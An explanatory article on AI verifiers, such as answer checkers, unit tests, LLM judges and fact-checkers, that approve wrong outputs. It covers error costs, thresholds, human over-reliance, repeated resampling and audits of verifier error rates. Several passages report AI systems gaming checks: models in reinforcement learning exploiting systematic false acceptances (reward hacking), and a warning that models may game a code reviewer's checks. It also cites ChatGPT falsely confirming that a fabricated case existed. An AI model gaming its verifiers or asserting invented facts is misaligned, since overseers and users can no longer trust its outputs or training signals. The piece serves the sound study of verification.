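# When AI verifiers approve wrong outputs: the costs of false approval and its effect on human checking

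## How an AI verifier's approval can be wrong

An AI verifier is a program or model that judges whether an output is correct, safe or acceptable. Developers use verifiers to grade a model's answers during training, software companies use them to review code, and fact-checking services use them to label claims. Much of what they check comes from AI systems, which produce text and code faster than people can read it. A verifier can err by rejecting a good output or approving a bad one. The two errors can have quite different consequences, because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once something has passed a check. A wrong approval may do more damage than no check at all, though that depends on who receives it and what they would otherwise have done.

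Suppose a reviewer is checking a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence, and one sentence gives the wrong year for a treaty. Working alone, the reviewer would have looked up the treaty and found the mistake. But an AI fact-checker has marked the sentence "accurate" and given a well-written paragraph of reasoning, so the reviewer agrees. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with paid raters checking sentences from Gemini models. Raters who saw the fact-checker's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse on the sentences it had misjudged than raters who had no help. The comparison covers only sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, so it describes hard cases rather than ordinary ones.

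In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California employment case, the plaintiff's attorney drafted the appeal briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, ran them through other AI platforms to check for errors, and filed them without reading the enhanced versions. In September 2025 the court imposed a $10,000 sanction (opinion on FindLaw). It found that 21 of the opening brief's 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated (opinion reprinted in APTA, *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities*, 2025). Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (2025) that the extra platforms reinforced the errors because each received properly formatted citations and could not detect fabrications. This explanation is plausible, but the opinion does not record what the other platforms returned, so they may have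 approved the quotations or flagged some that the attorney never looked at.

The *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023) describes an older case with an explicit approval. A New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had supplied was real, and ChatGPT wrongly replied that it "does indeed exist". The lawyer's first affidavit suggested that this exchange came before the filing. A later declaration put it after the court had demanded an explanation, when the lawyer already suspected that the decision was not real. If the later account is right, the approval cannot have caused the lapse. Court records can establish that an error got past an AI check, but finding out what the lawyer would have done without the check requires experiments with a comparison group.

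### The kinds of verifier and who receives the verdict

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a stored key. Small programming shortcuts can make it approve wrong answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested a checker that took the first number in a response as the answer, so it accepted responses that mentioned the right number first and then concluded with a wrong one. A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a program that handles only those inputs still passes.

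Proof checkers such as Lean, which check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, come closest to certainty. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone mistranslated the original problem into that statement, Lean will still approve a valid proof of it.

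The remaining kinds of verifier are AI models. A reward model, typically trained on human preferences, scores an output. Some reward models score each step of the reasoning separately. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to decide whether an answer is right, sometimes using a reference answer or a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. An AI fact-checker searches for outside evidence. Jain and colleagues built one that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, writes its reasoning and gives a rating. It does this 50 times and takes the most common rating among the runs that pass a format check. Its confidence is the share of those runs that gave that rating.

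Whether a verifier tends to be too strict or too lenient depends more on exactly what it checks and who built it than on which of these kinds it is. Gupta and Joshi find that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers and that LLM judges mostly err by approving wrong ones, but they find exceptions to both patterns.

An AI verifier's approval takes different forms depending on who or what receives it. A model in training receives a reward of 1. A human reviewer sees a label beside the work, such as "accurate" for a rater, or a code review with no complaints for a programmer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer checks every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI. The public sees a fact-check attached to a post or headline. A reviewer can open the source and check it again, but few readers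 will, and the training algorithm can't unless its designers give it a better check.

### Four outcomes and their names

Whatever the verifier and whoever the recipient, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Output is correct or safe | Output is wrong or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier approves** | Correct approval | **False acceptance.** Machine learning papers: false positive. Alarm and medical studies: miss, or false negative |
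| **Verifier rejects** | **False rejection.** Machine learning papers: false negative. Alarm studies: false alarm, or false positive | Correct rejection |

"False positive" and "false negative" can switch meanings between fields because a "positive" is whatever an instrument is meant to detect. Papers on training treat a correct answer as the thing to detect, so a false positive is a wrong answer that gets a reward. A smoke alarm is meant to detect fire, so a false positive is an alarm when there is no fire. Both usages appear in writing about software. Signal65's *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools* (2026), an industry comparison, uses "false positive" for a report of a bug that doesn't exist. Ray, writing about the verifiers that grade code during training, uses it for a broken program that passes. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion because they describe what the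 verifier did.

The false-acceptance rate also differs from the residual error. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a base rate of 10 percent, and a verifier approves 20 of the wrong answers along with 880 of the 900 correct ones. The false-acceptance rate is 20 percent, because the verifier approved 20 of the 100 wrong answers. The residual error, which is the rate that matters to someone who sees only approved work, is about 2 percent, because 20 of the 900 approved answers are wrong.

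### Why the two errors may differ in cost

When a verifier wrongly rejects an output, someone usually reviews it. A programmer whose sound code is rejected checks it, finds nothing wrong and resubmits it, losing only the time this took. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for audit sampling, similarly classes the risk of wrongly concluding that an account is misstated as a matter of the audit's efficiency. A false approval prompts no such review, so the faulty code goes into the product or the invented quotation goes to the court. The next person also has less reason to look for errors, since the work has already passed a check.

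Many verifiers' rejections are also stronger evidence than their approvals. A failed unit test reveals a fault, but a passed one shows only that the tested inputs didn't reveal any, so people who read "passed" as "correct" infer too much. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls a verifier "one-sided" if its rejections are nearly always right but a noticeable share of its approvals are wrong. It proposes treating rejected outputs as trustworthy counterexamples and approved ones only as candidates that nobody has yet refuted.

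False rejections can also go uncorrected, although the argument so far assumes that somebody notices them and tries again. An automatic filter may discard a correct answer without telling anyone. A fact-checker that labels a true claim false may lead readers to disbelieve it, and they have no more reason to investigate than readers of a wrong approval have. Frequent false rejections also teach people to ignore the checker. OpenAI reports that it deliberately had its AI code reviewer find somewhat fewer real bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because users bypass a noisy tool. In effect, the company allowed more false acceptances so that its developers would not ignore the tool. Signal65 likewise calls false alarms the most disruptive output that such a tool can produce. Both are judgements about what programmers will tolerate, and neither comes from an experiment, but they identify a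 real limit, because warnings can't help people catch errors if nobody reads them.

Strictness alone does not make a verifier good, since one that rejected everything would never approve a wrong output but would also reject every correct one. In one of Ray's tests, a standard validator rejected all 80 faulty commands it received, but it could not parse any of them. Ray warns that a verifier in real use may need to accept several valid formats, and that too much strictness can increase false rejections. Whether false approvals or false rejections do more harm overall in a given setting depends on how often the outputs being checked are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does there.

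### Three routes from a false acceptance to harm

In the simplest case, a verifier approves a wrong answer and somebody acts on it. The harm can be serious, but it cannot by itself make a verifier worse than no check. Without the verifier, the same wrong answer would have gone out, along with the wrong answers the verifier stopped. (False rejections and the expense of running the check are separate problems.) An approval can leave people worse off than they would have been without it only if something else changes too.

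An AI verifier can change how carefully people check. Researchers call the problem over-reliance but define it differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect AI advice. Jain and colleagues use a stricter test, in which people over-rely if they do worse with the AI's help than without it on the items the AI got wrong. Only the stricter test measures whether the help did harm, since a person who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone.

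People can over-rely on a model without measurably losing accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on people who saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its incorrect answers more often than not, which is over-reliance in the ordinary sense. But on the questions the model got wrong, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without help, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By contrast, over-reliance did reduce the accuracy of the Google DeepMind raters who saw verdicts with reasoning.

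People may also do less checking of items that the verifier has not approved. When a checker puts warnings on only some items, people may assume that it has approved the rest, which researchers call the implied truth effect.

False approvals during training can cause harm even if no human reads the approved outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to the same problem, a verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. If the verifier wrongly approves one of eight responses and correctly rejects the other seven, the wrong response is the only one rewarded, and the algorithm shifts the model towards whatever features it had. Ray argues that this links false acceptances more directly than false rejections to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without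 doing the task.

A model can learn to exploit only some false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of what a response looks like, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as a keyword or a format. A model cannot learn to trigger random errors, but a false acceptance is exploitable if the model can produce the feature that causes it often enough for training to reinforce it.

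A verifier that makes fewer errors can still lead to worse training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a verifier that accepted any number within an interval around the right answer. The experimenters then halved the interval and put all of it on one side of the right answer. The verifier approved fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the lopsided interval kept pushing the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

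A verifier can change how both people and models behave. Trębacz warns that developers may rely too much on OpenAI's code review and that models may game its checks. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model. If both problems happened together, the model would produce more of the bugs that developers had stopped looking for.

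## Theory: what an approval is worth

Many verifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the minimum score an output needs to pass. That threshold determines how often the verifier approves wrong outputs and how often it rejects correct ones. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. The worth of an approval also depends on which model produced the output and who is reviewing it. A check that is useful on one model's answers may be nearly useless on another's, and it may help a hurried reviewer but harm a careful one.

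### Scores and thresholds

*Beyond detection rate*, a paper on lapses of attention, describes the basic model. All the evidence about an item is combined into a score on a single scale. The two kinds of item (here, correct and wrong answers) have different average scores, but their scores overlap. The decision-maker picks a threshold and responds one way above it and the other way below it.

Suppose an LLM judge gives correct answers an average score of 70 and wrong answers an average of 50, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With a pass mark of 60, the judge approves 16 percent of the wrong answers and rejects 16 percent of the correct ones. Raising the pass mark to 70 means it approves only about 2 percent of the wrong answers but rejects half of the correct ones. Lowering it to 50 has the reverse effect. No pass mark eliminates both errors,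 because some wrong answers score higher than some correct ones. Reducing both at once requires a judge whose average scores for correct and wrong answers are further apart relative to the spread.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these options together. It plots the share of correct answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass, with one point for each threshold. The three pass marks above give the points 84% correct and 16% wrong, 50% and 2%, and 98% and 50%. A judge that guessed would produce a straight diagonal line, while a good judge produces a curve that climbs steeply before it flattens. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the curve for a single question and a single generator (the model that writes the answers). The restriction is sensible because a different generator makes different mistakes, which the same judge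 may find harder or easier to spot.

### The cheapest threshold

Which point on the curve to choose depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so signal detection theory alone cannot settle it. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes a commuter who looks out of the window each morning, drives if it looks like rain, and cycles otherwise. Driving on a dry day and cycling in the rain are both mistakes, but most people would mind one more than the other.

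Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection, and suppose the evidence gives a probability p that an output is wrong. Approving it has an expected cost of p × C_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FR. Approval is cheaper when the former is smaller, which rearranges to:

p < C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

If false acceptances and false rejections do equal harm, the verifier should approve any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If a false acceptance does 20 times as much harm, the verifier should approve an answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, so it should reject an answer that has a 6 percent chance of being wrong. Out of 100 such answers, 94 would be right and 6 wrong, so rejecting them all would do 94 units of harm, while approving them all would do 6 × 20 = 120. Anyone who only counted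 mistakes would call the verifier far too strict, because 94 of the 100 rejections would be mistakes.

Converting a judge's raw score into a probability of error requires the base rate of errors. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is wrong given its score equal the odds before anyone saw the score, multiplied by how much more common that score is among wrong answers than among correct ones. For the judge above and a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the best pass mark is 64 if 10 percent of the answers are wrong, 75 if half are wrong, and 86 if 90 percent are wrong. At these pass marks the judge approves 73 percent, 31 percent and under 6 percent of the correct answers. So a pass mark tuned on a reliable generator is much too lenient for an unreliable one, even if the two bell curves don't change.

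In practice, the scores a verifier gives can also shift with the model that generated the answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the scores that 19 reward models gave to a larger and a smaller Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared (9 of 19, about what chance would produce). A unit test has no pass mark to adjust, since a program either passes or fails.

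The rule also explains how a filter can do harm when false acceptances carry no penalty. Iyengar studied an AI agent that wrote patches for real software issues, and a language model rated each patch. When the agent had only one attempt at each issue, discarding every patch rated below 0.5 reduced the share of issues it resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. The filter discarded some correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. The share of issues resolved treats a wrong patch and a missing patch as equally bad, so C_FA is zero and the best policy is to approve everything. A company that would rather have no patch than a broken one might still want the filter.

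### A third verdict

A verifier can also answer "unsure" and pass the output to someone who will check it properly. If that check costs c and is always correct, the verifier should approve when p × C_FA is below c, reject when (1 − p) × C_FR is below c, and otherwise answer "unsure".

If a false rejection costs 1, a false acceptance 20 and a proper check 0.5, the verifier should approve only outputs with less than a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, reject only those with more than a 50 percent chance, and refer the rest to the person. With only two verdicts, it would approve the referred outputs below 4.8 percent and reject those above, so the option to refer reduces both kinds of error. For example, rejecting an output with a 30 percent chance of being wrong costs 0.7 on average, while referring it costs 0.5.

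The third verdict is worth having only if c is below C_FA × C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR), which is about 0.95 here. When a false acceptance costs far more than a false rejection, this means roughly that the proper check should cost less than a false rejection. If the person sometimes misses errors too, c has to include the cost of those misses, and a narrower range of outputs is worth referring.

Both "unsure" and "not checked" give the reader a reason to check the output, but they carry different information. An "unsure" verdict is evidence about the output, and in this example it puts the chance of error between 2.5 and 50 percent. "Not checked" leaves the chance of error at the base rate, as long as the choice of which outputs to skip didn't depend on their quality. A system that marks only rejected outputs makes skipped outputs look the same as approved ones, which can lead to the implied truth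 effect.

### How many approved outputs are wrong

The residual error depends on three rates: the base rate of errors (b), the false-acceptance rate (F) and the false-rejection rate (R). Of all outputs, a share b × F is wrong and approved, and a share (1 − b) × (1 − R) is correct and approved. The residual error is therefore:

bF / (bF + (1 − b)(1 − R))

Suppose a verifier approves 10 percent of wrong outputs and rejects 5 percent of correct ones, and it checks 1,000 outputs from each of three generators.

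| Outputs wrong before the check | Wrong outputs approved | Correct outputs approved | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 475 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 90 | 95 | 49% |

The verifier and its error rates are the same in every row. An approved answer is almost certainly correct if it comes from the most reliable generator, but has only about a 50 percent chance of being correct if it comes from the least reliable one. Readers told that an answer was "approved by a checker that catches 90 percent of errors" therefore can't work out how likely it is to be correct unless they also know the base rate, meaning how often the generator is right.

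An approval divides the odds of error by (1 − R) / F, which is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, for this verifier. This ratio measures how much evidence an approval provides, and it depends far more on false acceptances than on false rejections. Eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 10, while halving false acceptances would raise it to 19. A verifier's overall accuracy can therefore improve a good deal without making its approvals much more trustworthy. Theories of training with random verifier errors use a difference, 1 − F − R, known as the Youden index, instead of this ratio.

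The false-acceptance rate can change with the generator. Iyengar measured it on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, using the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. The original tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31 percent of the wrong programs from GPT-4o. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for a verifier that works without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent as the generator got stronger. A plausible reason is that a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work.

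*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) finds that weaker models produce more "false positives" on the same tests. Its figure is the residual error, the share of approved programs that are wrong, so the finding can hold even if the tests catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. Suppose a weak model gets 90 percent of programs wrong and the tests pass 1.5 percent of those, while a strong model gets 15 percent wrong and the tests pass 31 percent of those. If the tests pass every correct program, the residual error is about 12 percent for the weak model and 5 percent for the strong one. The strong model's approved programs are more likely to be correct because it makes far fewer mistakes to begin with.

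### Adding a human reviewer

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody reads the approved outputs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the same verifier approves 10 of them. A reviewer who works alone and catches 70 percent of errors misses 30. With the verifier, that reviewer could skip every approved output and only 10 errors would remain. A reviewer who catches 95 percent alone misses only 5, so skipping the approved outputs would double the number of errors to 10.

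To generalise, let m be the share of errors that the reviewer misses when working alone, and n the share of wrongly approved outputs that the reviewer fails to catch after seeing the approval. The verifier reduces the number of errors when:

F × n < m

If approved outputs go unread, n is 1, and the verifier helps only if its false-acceptance rate F is lower than the reviewer's own miss rate m. If the reviewer still reads them with some care, the break-even point is n = m / F. For the careful reviewer this is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, so the approvals do harm once that person misses more than half of the errors the verifier let through. For the weaker reviewer m / F is 3, and since n cannot exceed 1, the approvals cannot make things worse. The base rate b does not affect the break-even point, because the number of errors missed grows in proportion to b with or without the verifier.

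The condition assumes that somebody repairs every wrong output the verifier rejects, and it counts only the errors that remain, not the reviewer's time. In the example, the verifier approves 865 outputs. The careful reviewer who skips them avoids 865 readings but leaves 5 extra errors. Skipping them is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth less than 173 readings, so a newsletter editor and a hospital pharmacist could reasonably make different decisions about the same verifier.

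Experiments can measure how far n rises when people see an approval, and studies of alarms and medical scans have measured changes of this kind. How far n could rise can be partly calculated, because it depends on whether the reviewer and the verifier miss the same errors.

### Shared blind spots

The careful reviewer misses 5 of the 100 errors when working alone. The table shows how many errors remain when the verifier is used, depending on which errors those 5 are.

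| The reviewer's 5 misses | Errors left if the reviewer reads approved outputs as carefully as before | Errors left if approved outputs go unread |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the verifier's mistakes | 0.5 | 10 |
| All among the 10 that the verifier approves | 5 | 10 |
| All among the 90 that the verifier rejects | 0 | 10 |

If the reviewer's and verifier's mistakes are independent, an attentive reviewer catches 95 percent of the errors that the verifier let through, and that rate could fall to 50 percent before the verifier did any harm. If the two tend to miss the same errors, even a fully attentive reviewer misses half of the wrongly approved outputs. The verifier then brings no benefit, and any drop in attention makes the result worse than having no verifier.

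A verifier helps when it catches errors the reviewer would have missed, and does harm when it approves errors the reviewer would have caught but no longer does. If it misses every error the reviewer would miss, it brings no benefit but can still do harm. The weaker reviewer fares better, because even if they would have missed all 10 wrongly approved outputs anyway, the verifier still catches 20 other errors they would have missed.

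A second AI verifier helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. When an output must pass two verifiers that each approve 10 percent of wrong outputs, 1 percent of wrong outputs get through if the verifiers' mistakes are independent, and 10 percent if they are identical. The evidence on AI judges points to heavily overlapping mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

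Voting among judges that share blind spots can reduce the value of an approval. Iyengar shows that more votes help if and only if they raise the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On MATH-500, moving from one judgement to the majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The ratio of the two rates, which measures the evidence in an approval, fell from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting led the judges to accept a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7 percent more correct ones. When the system chose among 64 attempts at each question, the larger vote added 4.8 percentage points to its success rate. On MATH-500, the larger vote never changed the success rate by more than 0.3 points in either direction, though it used nine times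 as many calls.

These judges are all language models, and their errors may overlap less with people's than with each other's. But a human reviewer who sees the same fluent paragraph and plausible citation as the judge has some of the same reasons to be fooled.

### Trying again until something passes

The break-even condition assumed that somebody repairs rejected outputs. Often a system instead generates new outputs until the verifier approves one. Each wrong output is then another chance for a false approval.

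Iyengar gives a formula for this. Let a be the chance that a single attempt is both correct and approved, and s the chance that it is approved at all. With N attempts at one problem, the chance of submitting a correct answer is:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The right-hand bracketed term is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The ratio a / s is the share of approved answers that are correct, and it does not depend on N. With the verifier from the worked example and a generator that is right 10 percent of the time, a is 0.095 and s is 0.185.

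| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | System submits a correct answer | System submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% | 48% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 51% | 49% |

With 20 attempts, the generator almost always produces at least one correct answer, but the system submits a correct one only about half the time. Regenerating rejected outputs also changes the comparison with a human reviewer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. If someone repairs every output the verifier rejects, 90 errors remain. If the system regenerates each rejected output until it passes, about 486 remain. A reviewer who catches only 70 percent of errors, and who gained from the verifier in the earlier comparison, would leave 270 when working alone, which is fewer than the regenerating system leaves.

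Stroebl and colleagues demonstrated the ceiling with real models. They generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each problem in MBPP, a similar benchmark. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and much larger sets of tests determined which passing programs were correct. A strong model's first attempt was often more accurate than a weaker model's passing programs. In those cases the weaker model could not catch up however many attempts it made, because more attempts produce more passing programs without making them more accurate. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the numbers are out of date, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any generator whose verifier sometimes approves wrong answers. The gap in these experiments came largely from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests for those problems would have closed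 much of it.

They then scored the results, giving 1 point for a correct program, subtracting a set number of points for a wrong program that passed, and giving nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though making more attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. By the cost rule, a penalty of 4 makes submitting worthwhile only if the residual error is below 1/5, and the error tends to rise with further attempts. On a single problem it stays the same however many attempts the model makes, but problems differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, and those still unsolved are mostly ones it can hardly do, where a passing program is much more likely to be wrong. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the residual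 error rose only slowly, and at low penalties those models could benefit from many more attempts.

A system that can make many attempts can raise its verifier's threshold until nearly everything is rejected. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much this can improve accuracy. As the threshold rises, fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones pass, and the ceiling on accuracy depends on how fast one group shrinks relative to the other. On the ROC curve, this is the slope at the extreme left, where false acceptances approach zero. If the strictest usable threshold passes 20 percent of correct answers and 2 percent of wrong ones, the slope there is 10. A generator that is right 10 percent of the time then cannot exceed 53 percent accuracy. A slope of 100 would allow 92 percent. If some threshold passes a few correct answers and no wrong ones, accuracy can reach 100 percent.

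For the bell-curve judge described earlier, the slope grows without limit, so in theory enough attempts would give perfect accuracy, but this result depends on the assumed shape. A real judge may give its highest score to a certain kind of wrong answer, and then no threshold will exclude it. The few highest-scoring answers determine the ceiling on accuracy but have little effect on the judge's average accuracy, so the average is a poor guide to the ceiling.

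Dorner and colleagues prove that, even for a well-behaved curve, results from a small number of attempts are generally compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfection. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a small Qwen model to generate answers and two larger ones to verify them. The two verifiers led to the same accuracy when the system drew few answers per problem, but a clear gap opened as it drew more. Taking the first answer that scored above a threshold was more accurate than drawing a fixed number and keeping the best, for the same average number of attempts, but the two methods reached the same accuracy in the long run.

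The ceiling may also apply to training. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Dorner and colleagues prove that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy for a pass-or-fail reward produces the same outputs as sampling the starting model repeatedly until one passes. They suggest that a model trained against an imperfect verifier therefore has the same ceiling, but they don't claim to have shown this for real training runs.

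### Who asks for the approval

Resampling puts pressure on a verifier because a system keeps submitting outputs. A related problem, which economists call adverse selection, arises when people or companies choose whether to submit anything. If those with something to hide are more eager to get approval, the approved group can be worse than the group that never applied.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for adverse selection among websites. Companies such as TRUSTe sold seals that sites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and it earned a fee only when it granted a seal. Edelman compared sites with and without a seal among about half a million of the most popular sites on a large US internet provider's list. To decide which sites deserved trust, Edelman used ratings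 from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each download on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware.

SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, or 5.4 percent, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of domain. It also held among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automatic test. One certified site that promised free gifts sent 485 emails a week to a test address.

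A seal, like any verifier's approval, is useful only if trustworthy sites receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman's counts imply that 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones had a TRUSTe seal. The evidence ratio was therefore below 1, and a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

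A rival seal from BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a more detailed evaluation. Only 3 of its 287 sites, about 1 percent, were untrustworthy. Edelman takes this as a sign that stricter checks gave the seal some value. That is plausible, but three sites are very few. The estimated link between the seal and trustworthiness was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it had the opposite sign among sites with downloads or forms. The programme grew slowly, had a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones.

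Edelman suggests that sites keep paying for a seal that is a bad sign because some visitors are slow to learn to ignore it. In this account, the first members are reputable and give the seal a good name, which less reputable sites then pay to use. TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 2.2 percent of 319 a year later and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4 percent figure covers only members on the list of popular sites.) Edelman had to apply recent ratings to the old lists, so a site that became untrustworthy later counts as untrustworthy from the start.

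The main result also calls for caution. SiteAdvisor measured things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules, so some of the 50 sites may have met the standard TRUSTe actually set, though probably not the one visitors imagined. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses. When an earlier version appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither figure is enough to decide whether the conclusion is right. A strict certifier with mostly honest applicants could refuse 12 percent of them, and so could a lax one with many dishonest applicants.

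Approved work can be more likely to contain a fault than unchecked work, even when the verifier isn't lax. Suppose programmers send an AI checker only the code they have doubts about, and half of that code is faulty, while 5 percent of the code they feel sure of is faulty. With the verifier from the worked example, 9.5 percent of the approved code is still faulty. That is far below the 50 percent before the check, but almost twice the rate in the code that was never checked. A colleague who reads files marked "approved" less carefully than unmarked ones is therefore giving less attention to the files that are more likely to contain a fault.

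## Audits: how often verifiers approve wrong outputs

The worked examples above used invented error rates. To measure real error rates, researchers audit a verifier. They collect a fixed set of outputs, use a more reliable method to determine which are correct, run the verifier on all of them and count its mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 problems from each of four collections of maths problems, with two answers to each written by language models. GPT-4o labelled all 8,000 answers by comparing them with the reference answers. Two people labelled a separate sample of 1,000, and their labels almost always matched GPT-4o's.

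An audit can't be more accurate than its labels, and the labels are sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that faulty references affect 11 percent of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

Many audits report precision and recall. Precision is the share of approved outputs that are correct, so the residual error is one minus precision. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier approves. Neither is the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier approves. If the generator is reliable, a verifier can have high precision and still approve many of the generator's errors.

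### Answer checkers

Checkers that compare a final answer with a key rarely approve a wrong one. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on maths answers from a strong open model, and about 99 percent or more of the approved answers were correct on every set of problems. The checkers also rejected some correct answers, such as an angle given as 45° where the key had π/4. On average, the best checker rejected 7 percent of correct answers, and the simplest, which mostly compares strings of characters, rejected 14 percent. On general science questions, whose answers take more varied forms, at least 98 percent of approved answers were correct, but the checkers rejected between 42 and 65 percent of correct answers.

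*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) needed no labels because the way each test was built determined the right verdict. Xin automatically rewrote 4,990 reference answers, in some cases keeping the meaning, such as by adding a full stop, and in others changing it, such as by adding one to a number. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites that kept the meaning. Two of them were the same software library, math-verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of the failures under the library's default setting. Real models don't produce these rewrites equally often, as Xin points out, so the figures don't show how many of a model's correct answers would be rejected. They do show that readers can't tell how strict a checker was from its name alone.

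One of Xin's checkers also approved wrong answers, because it accepts any number within 0.01 percent of the reference. That tolerance is reasonable for a measured length but wrong for a count. When the reference was below 10,000, the checker rejected every answer that was off by one. When the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every such answer it gave a verdict on. Its average false-acceptance rate on these answers was 16 percent, which describes neither group.

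Ray used a related method called fuzzing, in which a program generates many altered answers and compares a verifier's verdicts on them with those of a stricter version. The verifiers with deliberately planted bugs accepted 83 percent of the wrong maths answers and 56 percent of the wrong programs. Fuzzing can therefore find such bugs before training starts, but these rates don't measure how common the bugs are in practice. Ray also ran math-verify on 60 wrong responses, and it accepted 10. All 10 mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer, so some users would not consider accepting them an error. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 percent of all the test responses, compared with 90 percent for math-verify.

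### Unit tests

When unit tests err, they mostly approve wrong programs. Programming contests publish a few example tests with each problem. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* measured how well these public tests work on programs written by two small Qwen models. The tests caught 82 to 91 percent of the wrong programs, but 20 to 67 percent of the programs that passed were wrong.

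Most of that range comes from differences in problem difficulty. For the smaller model, the public tests caught 91 percent of wrong programs on the CodeContests benchmark and 88 percent on the harder TACO benchmark. The residual error, the share of passing programs that were wrong, was 21 percent on CodeContests and 65 percent on TACO. These rates imply that about 75 percent of all the programs the model wrote for CodeContests and 94 percent of those it wrote for TACO were wrong.

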